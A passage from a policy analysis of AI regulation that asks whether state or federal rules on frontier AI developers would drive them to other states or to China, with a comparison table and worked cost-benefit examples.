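
The table applies findings about US states to competition between countries.

| Finding about US states | Does it apply to countries? |
|---|---|
| A government may decline a rule because most of the benefit goes to outsiders | Yes, and more strongly for countries with a small share of the world's people |
| Developers have expanded in California and New York under mild laws | Probably, since moving abroad is harder than moving to another state, but a country without a similar cluster of researchers has a weaker hold on them |
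| A developer that moves but keeps its customers is still subject to a law on sales | Yes, although fines may be harder to collect |
| Power companies and manufacturers shift production between existing plants | Partly, since developers can rent computing abroad unless governments restrict chips or data |
| Star scientists respond to tax differences between states | Only weakly, because immigration rules prevent many moves |
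| One compliance program can satisfy all three state frontier laws | Not necessarily, because countries' laws may differ much more |
| A federal minimum could limit how much developers gain by changing states | No, unless countries agree to a common minimum |

The evidence on relocation mostly overstates how easily developers would leave a country, because it comes from places with no internal borders. The evidence on coordination understates how hard it is for countries to coordinate, because New York could copy California without worrying that California would use the resulting delay to overtake it militarily.

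### Whether a federal rule only moves the argument to China

A federal rule would remove most of the reason to leave California for Texas, since developers would have the same duties in both. Opponents can make the same objection to a federal rule, with China in place of Texas. In its letter against SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz warned of losing developers to other states and to China, and wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up". The warning about China would apply equally to a federal law with the same duties, so it gives no reason to prefer federal rules to state ones.

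The United States could lose ground to China if its AI developers moved there or if they stayed and fell behind. A move is implausible because a developer would risk losing staff, investors and US government contracts, and Washington would probably try to stop it. The developer would also have to deal with Chinese regulators. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reports that Apple is withholding Siri AI from China while it works through Chinese regulatory requirements.

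Falling behind is a more serious concern, and how serious depends on whether a rule delays releases or slows research. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If a federal law delayed the release of every model by two weeks, their lead in released models would fall to five and a half months and stay there. If the law slowed all their research by 10%, they would lose 1.2 months of progress every year, and the lead would disappear in five years. Reporting duties like SB 53's shouldn't do either. The FRONTIER Act's outside verifiers and federal power to suspend models could cause longer delays, depending on how officials used them.

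Even a rule that helped Chinese developers might be worth having. Suppose it removed 100 units of risky training from the United States and caused 30 more in China. Americans might consider the training in China more dangerous because it could also strengthen a military rival. If they considered each Chinese unit three times as bad, the 30 units would count as 90 and the rule would still be slightly worthwhile, but at four times as bad they would count as 120 and outweigh the benefit. Supporters and opponents of a federal rule can agree about the danger from American models and still disagree about the rule, because nobody has measured how much risky training it would add in China, and how heavily to weigh that training is partly a matter of judgment.

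Congress also has a stronger incentive to regulate than a state does. In the first example, the state declined the rule because it would receive only $12 million of a $100 million benefit. The United States would receive the full $100 million, so Congress could reasonably accept the rule without any promise from China, as long as military losses and leakage didn't cancel out the gain.
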